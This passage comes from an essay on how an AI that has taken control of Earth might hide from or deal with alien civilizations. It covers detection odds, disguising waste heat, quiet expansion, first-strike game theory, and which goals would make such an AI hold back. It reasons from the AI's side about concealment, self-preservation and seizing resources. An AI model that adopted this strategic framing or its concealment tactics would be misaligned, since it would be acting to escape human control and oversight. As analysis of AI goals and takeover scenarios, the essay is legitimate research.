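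The simplest example in "Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" multiplies nine factors to get the chance of a civilization at any one star, and each factor could lie anywhere between 0 and 0.2. If we use the average, 0.1, for every factor, that chance is one in a billion. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then have about 100 civilizations, and the chance that it has none is about 4 in 10⁴⁴. But if we draw each factor at random from its range, the galaxy has no civilizations 21 per cent of the time, because several low values sometimes occur together.

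The uncertainty is far wider, mainly because nobody knows how easily life begins. When Sandberg and colleagues put their own ranges into the Drake equation, the mean number of detectable civilizations in the Galaxy was 27 million, but the median was only 0.32. The mean is so much higher because a minority of the possibilities include very many civilizations. Before considering any searches, they estimated a 52 per cent chance that we are alone in the Galaxy, and then calculated how different observations would change that estimate.

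| Observation | Chance that we are alone in the Galaxy |
|---|---|
| None yet | 52% |
| No civilization at 1,000 sampled stars | 53% |
| No civilization within about 59 light years | 57% |
| No galaxy-wide civilization among 100,000 galaxies | 66% |
| No lasting settlement has reached our part of the Galaxy | 99.6% |

Finding no signals in scans of stars raises the estimated probability that we are alone by only a few percentage points, while the absence of alien settlers raises it almost to certainty. The galaxy survey has an intermediate effect, partly because Sandberg and colleagues assumed only a 50% chance that galaxy-wide civilizations are possible.

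The 99.6 per cent figure holds only if we would notice settlers. If they could be here as a few dormant probes, the probability falls back towards 52 per cent. That starting figure is also disputable, because it reflects a judgment about how little we know of life's origin. Finding that life had begun twice, independently, in the solar system would be a good reason to lower it. However, Sandberg and colleagues still get a 41 per cent chance that we are alone when they set every other factor to the most optimistic published estimate.

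This further weakens the argument that an AI should take the silence as a warning, because there may well have been nobody else to build a superintelligence. An AI could still worry about hidden neighbors, but it would need a reason other than the silence.

### What Earth already shows

An AI on Earth that tried to hide would be starting late, because the atmosphere has long shown signs of life. The AI could not remove those signs without wrecking the biosphere, which would itself be a visible change. It could do more about signs of technology. *Earth Detecting Earth* (Sheikh, Huston and colleagues, 2025) calculates how far away a civilization with instruments like ours, including some under construction or planned, could detect our present technology.

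| Sign of technology | Greatest distance |
|---|---|
| Planetary radar, when the beam points at the observer | 12,000 light years |
| NASA's transmissions to distant spacecraft | 65 light years |
| Laser links to spacecraft | 5.9 light years |
| Nitrogen dioxide, mainly from burning fuel, at its 1980 peak | 5.7 light years |
| Mobile phone networks | 4 light years |
| City lights | 0.036 light years |

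The nearest star beyond the Sun is 4.2 light years away. Civilizations with telescopes no better than ours could barely detect Earth's technology unless they happened to be in the path of a radar or spacecraft beam. An AI could also turn off everything in the table.

Better telescopes could detect us from farther away. In Sheikh and colleagues' formula, the range of a radio receiver grows with the square root of its collecting area, so a receiver with 10,000 times the area could pick up our phone networks from 400 light years away. Blain notes that an array of telescopes spread across 100 times the Earth-Sun distance could make out details about 10 kilometres across from more than 300 light years away. An AI cannot assume that an older civilization lacks such telescopes.

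The AI also cannot control signals that have already left Earth. Sheikh and colleagues point out that our radar and spacecraft transmissions have not yet travelled as far as the ranges in the table, so they will keep reaching new observers even if the AI silences Earth.

Going silent would still help by shortening the time during which any one observer could notice Earth. Suppose a distant civilization checks each star once every 1,000 years and Earth's signals are strong enough for it to detect. It would have a 10 per cent chance of catching transmissions that lasted only a century, but would be certain to catch transmissions that lasted thousands of years. Under Ou's formula, silence can lower the AI's chance of detection, but only from the moment it begins.

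### The heat an AI would have to lose

An AI that stopped transmitting would still give off heat, because energy does not disappear when a machine uses it. If the AI captured all of a star's light and used it for computing, the same amount of power would eventually have to leave as waste heat, as *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors* (2023) explains. More efficient machines would do more computing with the energy but would not reduce the amount leaving. The exception, according to *NASA and the Search for Technosignatures* (2018), is power that a civilization sends out as organised transmissions, such as laser beams, which might themselves be visible.

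The power P that a sphere of radius R radiates at temperature T is

P = 4πR²σT⁴

where σ is a constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ watts per square metre per kelvin⁴. At 300 kelvin, each square metre gives off about 459 watts. The Sun's output is 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, so the AI would need about 8.3 × 10²³ square metres of surface. A sphere of that area has a radius of 2.6 × 10¹¹ metres, or 1.7 times the distance from the Earth to the Sun, slightly larger than the orbit of Mars. It would glow most brightly at a wavelength of about 10 micrometres, which is where infrared searches are already looking.

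An AI that used only as much power as humanity's current supply, about 2 × 10¹³ watts, could run 20,000 data centres of one gigawatt each. Earth absorbs roughly 6,000 times as much power from sunlight, so the extra heat would warm the planet by about a hundredth of a degree. Solar panels would add even less heat, because much of the sunlight they captured would have warmed the ground anyway. A distant observer would have great difficulty separating this warming from the effects of clouds and weather. Sheikh and colleagues cite an estimate that natural variation in an Earth-like planet's infrared glow is 50 times as large as the variation caused by the extra warmth of all our cities.

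However, the AI would have to stop growing. If its power use rose by 3 per cent a year from today's human level, after about 140 years its heat would equal 1 per cent of the sunlight Earth absorbs, and after a little over 1,000 years it would need the Sun's entire output.

### Ways to disguise the heat

One possible way to hide waste heat is to radiate it at a lower temperature, where there have been fewer searches. *Sunscreen* (2018) lists 10 to 100 kelvin as a range where astronomers would not yet have found it. But for a given power output, the radius of the sphere grows as 1/T². A sphere radiating the Sun's full output would be 172 times as wide as Earth's orbit at 30 kelvin, and at 3 kelvin its radius would be about a quarter of a light year.

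Releasing waste heat at a lower temperature would gain the AI little for most kinds of work. Sunlight leaves the Sun at about 5,800 kelvin, and an ideal engine can turn about 95 per cent of its energy into useful work if the waste heat is released at 300 kelvin, or about 98 per cent at 100 kelvin. The colder radiators would need 81 times the area. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. II* (2014) concludes from this trade-off that waste heat should usually be warm enough for ordinary infrared searches to find.

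The minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information is proportional to temperature, so a computer at 30 kelvin could in principle do ten times as much computing per unit of energy as one at 300 kelvin. *Slysh haloes* (2026) argues that a long-lived civilization short of energy might therefore run its computers cold, while one short of building material would do better with small, hot machines. An AI that wanted to compute for billions of years might run cold to save energy, which would make it hard to find even if it weren't trying to hide.

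A cold Dyson sphere could still be detectable, because the star would look too dim in visible light and the same total power would emerge at longer wavelengths. According to *Dyson Spheres* (2020), a sphere that blended into the microwave background, the faint 2.7-kelvin radiation that fills the universe, would need active cooling and some other way to get rid of the star's energy. The background also varies across the sky, so the sphere would have to look different from each direction. Curtis and colleagues describe a survey that checked about three million galaxies for complete enclosures slightly warmer than this background and found none.

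The AI might instead send its heat where it thinks nobody is watching. Blain suggests that a civilization could keep most of its structure cool and direct a hot exhaust out of the plane of the Galaxy, away from most stars. The exhaust would push the star like a rocket. A Sun-like star that emitted all its power in one direction would speed up by 20 kilometres per second over a billion years, but two exhausts pointing in opposite directions would cancel each other's push.

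This would work only if the AI knew where the observers were, since anyone in the beam would see an unusually bright source. The AI could do less useful work with a hotter exhaust, and almost none if the exhaust were as hot as the star's surface. The equipment might also be impractically large. *Sunscreen* points out that a lens or mirror must be larger than the heat source to narrow the beam, which is much harder for a structure the size of a planetary orbit than for a star. The AI could hide more simply by using less power.

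### Expanding without being seen

An AI might limit itself to using little power at each star but spread to a great many stars. Some writers have proposed this as an alternative to the grabby-aliens model. In their proposal, "quiet expansionist" civilizations spread as widely as grabby ones but make no visible changes and let new life evolve, intervening only to stop a newcomer from becoming a rival. Such civilizations might already be in the solar system.

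A civilization might stay quiet because it fears other expanders, wants to study young civilizations, or would struggle to control a large number of colonies. It's less clear that every colony would stay quiet, and one that broke away and began building collectors around stars would be visible to everyone. Defenders reply that the loyal colonies would greatly outnumber it and could stop it early. Critics also suspect that quiet civilizations would spread more slowly, because they would have less power for launches, and would lose territory to louder ones. This depends on how much power expansion needs. If a small probe can build the next one from an asteroid, enclosing a star would do little to speed it up.

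Our existence could be evidence for quiet expanders, because species like ours can arise inside their territory but not inside that of grabby civilizations. The self-indication assumption favors hypotheses with more observers like oneself, so a reasoner who accepts it should give more weight to the hypothesis that quiet expanders exist. Without that assumption, there is much less reason to believe in them. Quiet expanders also do not explain why humans appeared so early, unless they eventually stop new life from arising.

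Whatever the odds that such aliens exist, an AI could adopt their policy. The price would be nearly all the available energy.

| Policy | Total power | Compared with the Sun's output |
|---|---|---|
| Human-level power on one planet | 2 × 10¹³ watts | 1 part in 19 trillion |
| Human-level power at each of 10,000 stars | 2 × 10¹⁷ watts | 1 part in 1.9 billion |
| Human-level power at each of the Galaxy's 300 billion stars | 6 × 10²⁴ watts | 1.6 per cent |
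| All the light of one Sun-like star | 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts | 100 per cent |

An AI that occupied every star in the Galaxy on these terms would have less than a sixtieth of the power of one that stayed in the Solar System and enclosed the Sun. It would gain far more matter, many separate backups and a presence near any future rival, but very little extra computing capacity.

The AI could use much more energy if it had to hide only from observers in other galaxies. When Curtis and colleagues added a simulated civilization using 15 per cent of the starlight to spiral galaxies, they detected only about a fifth of them. Their search would probably have missed a civilization using 10 per cent of the light of a galaxy like ours, or about 3 billion times the Sun's output. Observers in the same galaxy could detect such a civilization much more easily, because they could examine the altered stars one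 by one.

### Which combinations are physically credible

An AI could stay quiet by remaining on Earth, using about as much power as humans do now, and giving up powerful radio beams and long-term growth. It could not hide that Earth has life, and a civilization with enormous telescopes might still notice its machines.

An AI that stays home can still be detected if it captures most of the Sun's light. Zackrisson and colleagues studied candidates for starlight capture whose apparent waste heat was only about 7 to 17 per cent of the star's light, and astronomers had picked these out from hundreds of light years away. Smaller amounts of heat might be mistaken for the glow of dust from colliding planets, which can absorb and re-emit 1 per cent or more of a star's light. But this much dust is rare around old stars, so the glow would attract astronomers' attention even if they did not suspect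 an AI.

Expansion that uses most of a galaxy's starlight would be visible from other galaxies, and no known disguise would reliably hide it. It is physically plausible for an AI to expand while using almost none of that light. Small installations around thousands of stars would be very hard to detect from a distance, although anyone who already had probes in the same systems could detect them.

Quiet expansion also leaves more options open than the other choices. An AI that has only placed small machines around stars can build collectors later, whereas one that encloses the stars cannot take back the light that reveals it. Waiting means losing the starlight it could have captured, but a star like the Sun will shine for about another 5 billion years, so a million years of caution would lose only 0.02 per cent of what remains.

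## Whether a detected AI would be attacked

Hiding lowers an AI's risk only if detection would raise it. That depends mostly on what the finder decides to do. A hostile finder would attack, and a peaceful one might too if it feared that the AI would otherwise attack first.

### When striking first beats waiting

*Dark Forest Theory* considers two equally strong civilizations that have located each other. Each can strike or wait. Let q be the chance that a strike destroys its target, r the chance that the other side strikes, M the loss from extinction and K the cost of a strike. A civilization that waits dies if the other side strikes and succeeds. One that strikes first is safe if it succeeds, but a failed strike reveals who launched it, and the target's return strike also succeeds with probability q. The expected values are:

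- Wait: −rqM
- Strike: −(1 − q)qM − K

Striking is therefore better when

r > 1 − q + K/(qM)

If extinction is far worse than the cost of a strike, the last term is close to zero, and an agent should strike when the chance that the other side will strike exceeds 1 − q, the chance that its own strike would fail. A larger M lowers the threshold towards 1 − q but never below it, so even an agent that fears extinction above all else should not strike at the slightest suspicion.

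The value of r depends partly on how frightened the other side is. Suppose 20 per cent of civilizations are hostile and always strike, while the peaceful ones strike only if that is safer. Ignoring K, a peaceful civilization's risk of destruction is:

| | Strikes succeed 90% of the time | Strikes succeed 30% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| It strikes first | 9% | 21% |
| It waits, and only hostile civilizations strike | 18% | 6% |
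| It waits, and half the peaceful ones strike too | 54% | 18% |
| It waits, and everybody strikes | 90% | 30% |

When strikes succeed 90 per cent of the time, striking is safer whatever the other peaceful civilizations do, so only striking is stable. At 30 per cent, there are two stable outcomes: the peaceful civilizations all wait or all strike, and in either case each is safer doing what the others do. A civilization that has no idea which to expect, and so treats them as equally likely, is slightly safer waiting. With this share of hostile civilizations, striking becomes safer for such a civilization once strikes succeed more than 40 per cent of the time, and it is the only stable choice above 80 per cent.

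The danger of being found therefore varies widely. An AI that waits has a 90 per cent chance of being destroyed if strikes usually work and every civilization uses them, but a 6 per cent chance if strikes usually fail and peaceful civilizations hold back.

These figures assume that each side has found the other. If the AI has not found the finder, the finder has less to fear. For example, if there is a one in four chance that the AI will ever locate the finder, a 20 per cent chance that the AI is hostile becomes a 5 per cent chance that it will strike. Waiting is then safer for the finder than attacking, even if its attack would succeed 90 per cent of the time.

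This made a large difference in Ou's first simulation, where a tenth of civilizations were hostile and strikes succeeded 70 per cent of the time. According to the formula, striking is safer under those conditions, but the habit of striking on sight almost died out among peaceful civilizations in all twelve runs. Most targets had not found their attackers, and failed or visible strikes harmed the attackers more than the threats they removed would have. The habit survived only when 30 per cent of civilizations were hostile, strikes succeeded 95 per cent of the time and no third party could see them.

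Ou's second simulation is more worrying for a new AI, because peaceful civilizations in it often attacked weaker ones, but attacked only 1 per cent of the equally strong ones they found. Their attacks were about as common when no civilization was hostile, because a strike on a weak neighbor nearly always worked and used up almost nothing. When Ou raised the attacker's loss from a strike from 0.05 to 5 per cent of the loss from extinction, such attacks nearly stopped. An AI that had just taken control of one planet would probably be one of the weaker civilizations.

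### The Hobbesian trap

In *A Game of Stars*, Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis (2018) argue that first contact could become a Hobbesian trap, in which two parties that would both prefer peace attack because each fears that the other will attack first. In their view, the two parties could not escape the trap by talking. On an influential view in the philosophy of language, words get their meaning from how people use them in a shared setting, so one can learn an unknown language by living among its speakers but not by exchanging signals across light years. Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis conclude that spreading even the location of an alien civilization would be dangerous, because anyone who knew it could easily make contact.

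The argument uses a two-player game of the Cold War in which war is the safer choice. But whether war is safer depends on how often strikes succeed, and being unable to communicate does not determine that. If strikes succeed only 30 per cent of the time, two civilizations that cannot communicate still have good reason to wait.

An AI's actions might also reassure others when its words cannot. Ou shows that a signal can prove goodwill if a peaceful sender would find it worth the sacrifice and a hostile one would not. Possible examples are irreversible disarmament and gifts of resources. An AI that visibly left nearby stars alone would be giving up something that a resource-hungry agent values highly. This would be a reason to stay unexpanded but not to stay quiet, since others would have to see the restraint to be reassured by it. But an AI that had held back for a thousand years could still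 expand afterwards, so the signal would be much weaker than irreversible disarmament.

Universe Today's *First Contact Could Turn Out Well for Humanity* describes a more hopeful reply by Steven Firth. He argues that both sides would gain so much from exchanging information that cooperation is the best strategy for each, and that both probably know this. His argument doesn't remove the trap, because both sides already prefer peace in Ou's game, and one may still attack because it cannot be sure what the other will do.

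### Deterrence across light years

Korhonen (2013), in *MAD with aliens?*, had earlier argued that the fear of retaliation would prevent most first strikes, as it did in the Cold War. An attacker escapes punishment only if it identifies every important target, hits them all hard enough, permanently destroys the victim's ability to strike back, and has no other civilization ready to act against it. If it is 95 per cent sure of each, the chance of punishment is

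1 − 0.95⁴ ≈ 0.185

If the attacker is 90 per cent sure of each, the figure is about 34 per cent. To lower it to 1 per cent, the attacker would have to be about 99.75 per cent sure of each.

Distance makes it hard for an attacker to be sure that a strike would wipe out its target. If a million civilizations were spread evenly through the Galaxy, neighbors would be about 200 light years apart. An attacker would see its target as it was 200 years earlier, and even a strike at nearly the speed of light would take another 200 years to arrive. In those roughly 400 years, the target might have built habitats far from its planet or sent out colony ships. With 100,000 civilizations, the total delay would be almost 900 years.

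A few survivors could make the attack pointless. Korhonen calculates that 5,000 people, growing in number by 1 per cent a year, could repopulate Earth in little more than 700 years. The correct figure is about 1,400 years, since 700 would require growth of 2 per cent. An AI could recover far faster from one surviving copy and a working factory.

Retaliation would not have to destroy the attacker to deter it. Korhonen cites a study that treated the ability to destroy any ten cities as enough to deter the United States or Russia. The ten largest American cities hold about 8 per cent of the country's people. A single interstellar probe could do more damage than that to a civilization living on one planet. A one-tonne probe moving at half the speed of light carries energy equivalent to about 3.3 gigatons of TNT, half as much as all the nuclear weapons on Earth.

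However, Korhonen's formula gives only the danger of attacking, and a frightened civilization would compare this with the danger of waiting. If it thought it had a 30 per cent chance of being destroyed by its neighbor, it might well accept an 18.5 per cent chance of retaliation. A study group of the American Joint Chiefs of Staff reasoned this way in 1954, when it proposed starting a war with the Soviet Union before the Soviets had enough thermonuclear weapons to be a serious threat. The United States did not do so, partly for moral and political reasons that an alien civilization might not share.

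Korhonen also thinks that a civilization too advanced for anyone to harm would have no reason to attack. Destroying a harmless species would not make such a civilization safer, and it could get resources more easily elsewhere. The most dangerous neighbors would then be those that could destroy the AI now but might be threatened by it later. Korhonen is especially wary of civilizations confined to one star system, because a single attack could wipe them out. An AI that stayed in its home system would be vulnerable in the same way, and fear might make it a danger to others.

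Mutual assured destruction also requires the victim to know who attacked it, and the essay *Colder Wars* argues that in space the victim often wouldn't know. On Earth, satellites can track a missile from launch, and the isotopes in fallout can identify the country that made a bomb. An interstellar attacker could push a comet out of the target's own outer system, which would not reveal where the attacker came from. It could even use a comet stolen from another system, so that the victim retaliated against the wrong party.

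If strikes succeed 30 per cent of the time, anonymity could make attacking safer than waiting. If nobody could trace a failed strike, the attacker would be no worse off afterwards than if it had waited, so its risk would be 0.7 × 6 per cent, or 4.2 per cent, compared with 6 per cent for waiting. But waiting would again be safer if the target had more than about an 11 per cent chance of tracing a failed strike. The essay's conclusion that pre-emptive strikes are almost guaranteed therefore requires attackers to be very confident of staying anonymous. They would also need to get past the target's defences, and according to the essay, it is unclear whether a planet's lasers would beat an asteroid that carried lasers of its own.

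### Neighbors nobody has seen

Jebari and Asker (2024) argue in *Saved by the Dark Forest* that the likely presence of other civilizations weakens the Hobbesian trap between an AI and a civilization it finds nearby. It would be a remarkable coincidence if the AI had found the only one, so there are probably many more it has not seen. If all of them attacked whatever they found, the AI and its neighbor would be unlikely to exist. They conclude that something must be preventing attacks, so the two sides have less reason to fear each other.

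The argument is stronger for an old civilization than for a new AI. Earth's survival is some evidence that any neighbors tolerate living planets, but much weaker evidence that they would tolerate an advanced AI. The unknown mechanism might also be that everybody hides, which would not protect an AI that had already been found.

Both sides would also have to accept the argument. Suppose both come to believe that only 5 per cent of civilizations are hostile, and that strikes succeed 90 per cent of the time. If each expects a peaceful neighbor to wait, waiting carries a 4.5 per cent risk and striking a 9 per cent risk, so peace is stable. But if each thinks a peaceful neighbor is as likely to strike as to wait, the risk of waiting is about 47 per cent. Jebari and Asker say that the two sides avoid the trap if each assumes the other is unlikely to attack.

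In September 2026, Dam published a more general result about unseen neighbors. Most of the earlier treatments Dam compares, including Ou's two-player game, assume that everybody who matters is known. Dam assumes that an agent can never be certain it has found everyone nearby, and asks how far it can then trust advice based only on a known neighbor.

In Dam's model, an agent has located one neighbor and chooses whether to strike it, collaborate with it or do neither. The agent wants to survive for as many time steps as possible. Agents it has not seen may attack it, help it or strike its neighbor, and their actions may depend on what the agent chooses. For example, they might punish it for striking or for not striking.

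Let m be the number of extra steps the agent expects from the better of two courses if no unseen agent acts. Let n be the number of steps after the first, and a the chance of surviving a step in which nobody attacks. The better course remains better, whatever else the agent believes about unseen agents, only if the chance w that one of them acts satisfies

w ≤ m / (m + a(n − 1))

The formula is like the break-even point of a bet. With probability 1 − w, no unseen agent acts and the agent gains m steps. With probability w, an unseen agent acts. In the worst case, it attacks the agent for choosing this course but would have protected it almost perfectly had the agent chosen the other, so the agent loses nearly a(n − 1) steps. The expected gain equals this worst-case expected loss when (1 − w)m = wa(n − 1), which gives the threshold.

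In Dam's example, a neighbor is certain to attack in every later step and has a 99 per cent chance of killing the agent each time. The agent's own strike has a 90 per cent chance of killing the neighbor, and the agent has a 90 per cent chance of surviving any step in which nobody attacks it. Over the current step and two later ones, the agent can expect to be alive at the start of 2.63 steps if it strikes and 1.91 if it does nothing. The gain is about 0.72 and the possible loss is 0.9, so the threshold is 0.72/(0.72 + 0.9), or about 0.445.

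| Later steps | Highest chance of an unseen agent acting | The same, if no unseen agent would help |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.445 | 0.471 |
| 6 | 0.398 | 0.473 |
| 200 | 0.039 | 0.474 |

The threshold is always below one half because the possible loss is always larger than the possible gain. Nobody attacks in the first step, so the two courses can differ only over the *n* − 1 steps after the first later step, and each of those can add at most *a* to the difference. A known neighbor can never produce the full difference because no attack is certain to succeed, but unseen agents that help after one course and attack after the other can come arbitrarily close to it.

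When the agent looks 200 steps ahead, striking gains it only about 7 steps of survival, because something else will probably kill it soon. Striking could also lose it about 179 steps, because a powerful unseen helper could have kept it alive for nearly all of the remaining steps. Without such helpers, the threshold stays near 0.47 however far ahead the agent looks.

Dam does not conclude that the agent should refrain from striking. Advice to wait or collaborate has the same weakness if it is based only on the known neighbor. Striking can still be right when the chance is above the threshold, but some beliefs about unseen agents would favor another course, so the agent needs a view about what those agents are likely to do. For instance, it can still conclude that it should wait if it has good reason to think that witnesses punish aggression. The result does not apply to an agent that knows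 every course other than striking would destroy it.

Unseen agents could even make it safer to be noticed. In another of Dam's examples, an agent's own strike reveals it to a weak enemy, which attacks it at once. A much stronger enemy is then less sure that the agent is still alive, so it uses its only attack elsewhere. On average, the agent is present at the start of 4.87 of the seven steps, compared with 1.97 if it does nothing. Dam chose the numbers to show that this can happen, and it is probably rare.

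### When growth looks like a threat

An AI that expands may frighten a neighbor that would have ignored it had it stayed home. Kuusela and Roy (2024), in *Higher-Order Reasoning under Intent Uncertainty Reinforces the Hobbesian Trap*, simulated a strong civilization watching a weaker one that might overtake it. In their model, an attack took effect instantly and always destroyed a weaker target. If the strong civilization had no moral objection to attacking, it always attacked. If it had a mild objection, it never attacked as long as it knew its rival had one too and expected that rival to act rationally.

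This changed when the strong civilization thought there was an even chance that its rival had no such objection. It then attacked in up to about 23 per cent of runs, mostly when it was fairly sure of being overtaken. The margin of error was almost 25 percentage points, so the simulation is weak evidence of how common these attacks would be. The reason for them is clearer. A rival with a mild objection has nothing to gain by destroying a civilization it has already overtaken, but a selfish rival might do it anyway.

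A new AI could easily look like such a rival. Its industry might grow much faster than human industry had, and a distant observer would have little evidence of what the AI wanted. Growing more slowly would give the observer less reason for alarm but leave the AI weak for longer.

The probes might look like weapons. Korhonen warns that a fast probe sent to a supposedly empty system could damage a hidden civilization, which might mistake this for an attack and strike back. A one-tonne probe at a tenth of light speed would hit with the energy of about 107 megatons of TNT. One of Ivliev's 10-kilogram probes, at a hundredth of light speed, would hit with about 11 kilotons. A light, slow probe would therefore make a poor weapon, though a neighbor might still worry about what a self-copying machine could build.

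### Dispersal and the time a strike takes

A strike is less likely to destroy an AI that has spread out. If the two sides differ in strength, a civilization that detects the AI should compare the chance that the AI will strike with the chance that its own strike would fail. The AI's power to destroy that civilization affects the risk of striking and the risk of waiting equally, so it doesn't change the comparison.

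Suppose a strike has a 90 per cent chance of destroying an AI at one site. The finder should attack if it thinks the AI is more than 10 per cent likely to strike. If the AI has ten sites, each with an independent 90 per cent chance of destruction, the chance of destroying them all is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent. The finder should then attack only if it thinks the AI is more than about 65 per cent likely to strike. A weakness shared by every site would remove most of this protection.

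The AI is in most danger while it is spreading. Suppose the finder puts the chance that the AI will strike at 5 per cent, and visible preparations raise that to 20 per cent. Before the preparations, the estimate is below the 10 per cent threshold for attacking an AI with one site. Once the AI has ten working sites, the estimate is far below the threshold, which has risen to 65 per cent. In between, the estimate is 20 per cent but the AI still has only one site, so a finder that could hit it immediately should do so.

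Light-speed delay protects the AI during much of this period. If a finder is d light years away and its weapon travels at a fraction v of light speed, the weapon arrives

d(1 + 1/v)

years after the AI first becomes visible. Ivliev's probes could reach the ten or so nearest star systems, within about 10 light years, in 1,000 years. A weapon travelling at a tenth of light speed could arrive within that time only from less than 91 light years away. Even if a million civilizations were spread evenly through the Galaxy, the expected number that close would be about 0.4. If weapons could travel at almost the speed of light, the distance would be 500 light years and the expected number about 67.

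The delay can also make a nearby finder act sooner, because it may lose its only chance to stop the AI if it waits to see whether the AI's growth is peaceful. A much more distant finder has less reason to hurry, because it can work out that the AI will have dispersed before any weapon arrives and that an attack would only create an enemy. Neither kind of delay helps if the finder already has armed probes in the solar system.

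The AI can choose when it becomes easy to detect. If it first sends out small, quiet probes and builds highly visible industry only after they have set up working sites in other systems, then by the time a distant observer notices it, a single strike can no longer destroy it. If it instead starts by enclosing the Sun with solar collectors, it becomes conspicuous while all its machines are still in one system.

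Delay also affects how much an AI should trust a plan based only on the neighbors it has found. In Dam's example with six later steps, the threshold rises from 0.398 to 0.768 if the nearest unseen agent needs five steps to respond instead of one. But the AI cannot be sure that nobody is closer, and an AI that plans for millions of years will look well beyond any such delay. Dam's analysis does not cover expansion, but similar arithmetic applies. Suppose dispersing would add 50 steps to the AI's expected survival, and the wrong reaction from unseen agents could take away 150. Dispersing is then the better choice regardless of what those agents are like only if the chance of their reacting is at most 25 per cent. Above that, the AI has to judge whether they would be more likely to punish it for spreading or to take advantage of it if it stayed at home.

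## Which goals would make an AI hold back

Two AIs could agree about every risk described so far and still rightly choose opposite courses, because they want different things. Suppose both believe that staying home gives them a 99.9 per cent chance of survival, while expanding gives them a 90 per cent chance of survival and, if they survive, a billion times the resources. If an AI counts its own destruction as worth zero, it should hold back only when

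0.999 × U(home) > 0.9 × U(expanded)

where U(home) is the value of surviving with the home system alone and U(expanded) is the value of surviving with everything the AI could take. Since 0.999/0.9 = 1.11, holding back is better only if expansion raises the value of survival by less than about 11 per cent.

### The same gamble with three goals

Let R be the AI's resources, measured in home systems, so that R is 1 if the AI stays home and a billion if it expands successfully. Each row of the table has its own units of value, so figures can be compared only within a row.

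| Goal | Utility function | Stay | Expand | Better choice | Expands if its chance of surviving is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear in resources | U = R | 0.999 | 900 million | Expand | 1 in a billion |
| Logarithmic | U = ln(1 + R) | 0.692 | 18.7 | Expand | 3.3 per cent |
| Nearly satisfied at home | U = 1 − e^(−5R) | 0.992 | 0.9 | Stay | 99.2 per cent |

An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible has a linear goal, and almost no danger would keep it at home.

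The logarithmic result is more surprising, because an AI with this goal gains less and less from each additional star. But a billionfold increase is about 30 doublings, and each doubling adds roughly the same value, so expansion makes survival about 30 times as valuable. The AI should still expand even if it counts every atom as a useful unit. The solar system has about 10⁵⁷ atoms, and expansion would then raise the value of survival by 16 per cent. The exception is an AI whose utility is plain ln R. Since ln 0 is minus infinity, it would regard destruction as infinitely bad and refuse any added risk.

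One star system gives the AI in the last row 99.3 per cent of the greatest value it could reach. Expanding would add at most 0.7 per cent, which doesn't justify a 10 per cent risk. With these odds, an AI should stay home if home provides more than about 90 per cent of the greatest value it could reach. Goals can be resource-satiable in Bostrom's sense without meeting this condition, since an AI that needed a whole galaxy to be satisfied would still have to leave home.

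An AI might also expand a little and stop. Suppose its utility is U = 1 − e^(−R), where R is the number of star systems it holds. One system then gives 63 per cent of the maximum and five give 99.3 per cent. If the AI could settle five systems with a 98 per cent chance of survival, its expected utility would be 0.97, compared with 0.63 for staying home and 0.9 for taking everything.

This kind of restraint is fragile if the AI has more than one goal. Suppose its main goal is fully met at home, but it also places a little value on each extra star system, without limit. Expansion is then better once each extra system is worth more than about one nine-billionth of the main goal. Thorstad uses the term "rapid swamping" for agents that can achieve enough of some goal to outweigh the harm of disempowering people, and argues that nobody has shown that AIs will be like this. An AI could avoid swamping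 if it valued restraint itself or if all its goals had limits.

Designers may have some influence over this. In Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill recommend giving AIs diminishing returns from resources, and suggest that such returns are a large part of why humans rarely try to take over the world. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026), Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues trained four language models towards the utility function u(x) = −e^(−αx), the same kind as in the table's last row. With α set at 0.01 per dollar, an agent with this function values a 50 per cent chance of $100 at about $38, so it would take a sure $40 instead. It would still prefer a 75 per cent chance of $600 to a sure $5.

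The researchers wrote a description of this character and trained each model to behave as if it were reading the description. When they changed the format of the questions, the best versions of two models made the intended choice 90 and 95 per cent of the time, compared with 46 to 57 per cent for models trained on the original format. A third model became too cautious and turned down gambles it should have accepted. These choices were hypothetical and mostly about money, so they are weak evidence of what an AI would do if it could expand across a galaxy.

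### Survival, risk and impatience

So far, destruction has had a value of zero, which suits an AI that values survival only as a means to other goals. If an AI also values survival for its own sake, destruction is worth −M, and M can be large enough to keep the AI at home. In the running example, the logarithmic AI should stay if destruction is more than about 260 times as bad as life at home is good, while the threshold for the linear AI is about nine billion times.

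Whether an AI would hold back also depends on what it counts as survival. A paperclip-making AI could accept its own destruction if a copy elsewhere went on making paperclips, so backups would protect nearly everything it cares about. An AI that cared about keeping one particular machine running would get no such protection, so it would have less reason to send out copies, though it might still want them as guards.

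Diminishing returns are one source of risk aversion. An AI might also dislike risk itself and give a good outcome less weight than its probability warrants. Suppose it squares the chance of survival, so that 90 per cent counts as 81 per cent and 99.9 per cent as 99.8. It should then hold back unless expansion raises the value of survival by more than 23 per cent. The atom-counting AI would therefore hold back, since it would gain only 16 per cent, but the linear AI's decision would not change.

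Impatience can keep even a linear AI from expanding, but it doesn't favor staying quiet. If the extra resources all arrive after 100,000 years and any attack comes immediately, the AI should stay unexpanded if it discounts the future by more than about 0.023 per cent a year. But attacks also take time. In the earlier example, a weapon launched from 50 light years away arrives in year 550. An AI that discounts by 1 per cent a year would lose only 0.4 per cent of the present value of its future even if that attack were certain, so it would have little reason to hide its industry. Impatience may also be a side effect of training for caution, since all four of the models that Dhoot and colleagues trained became more inclined to prefer immediate rewards.

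### Where the resources are and who uses them

The AI Bostrom describes, which cares only about its home planet, would stay home at these odds because it would use distant stars only to protect the planet. It would expand if it came to believe that doing so made the planet safer.

Other AIs might care about what strangers do with the stars. Suppose an AI has all it needs at home but hates something that a rival might build. If it stays, there is a probability g that a rival takes the surrounding space and does harm worth d, measured against a home value of 1. If it expands and survives, it prevents this. If it expands and is destroyed, the rival can still move in. The expected values are:

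- Stay: 0.999 − gd
- Expand: 0.9 − 0.1gd

Expansion is better when gd is greater than 0.11. For example, a 5 per cent chance of a rival doing harm three times as great as the value of home gives a gd of 0.15, which would justify expanding. Armstrong and Sandberg's defensive land grab could therefore appeal even to an AI with modest needs. But an AI that wants the universe to be full of happy beings, and doesn't mind who creates them, has much less reason to expand if its neighbors would also fill the space with happy beings.

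### How common restrained goals might be

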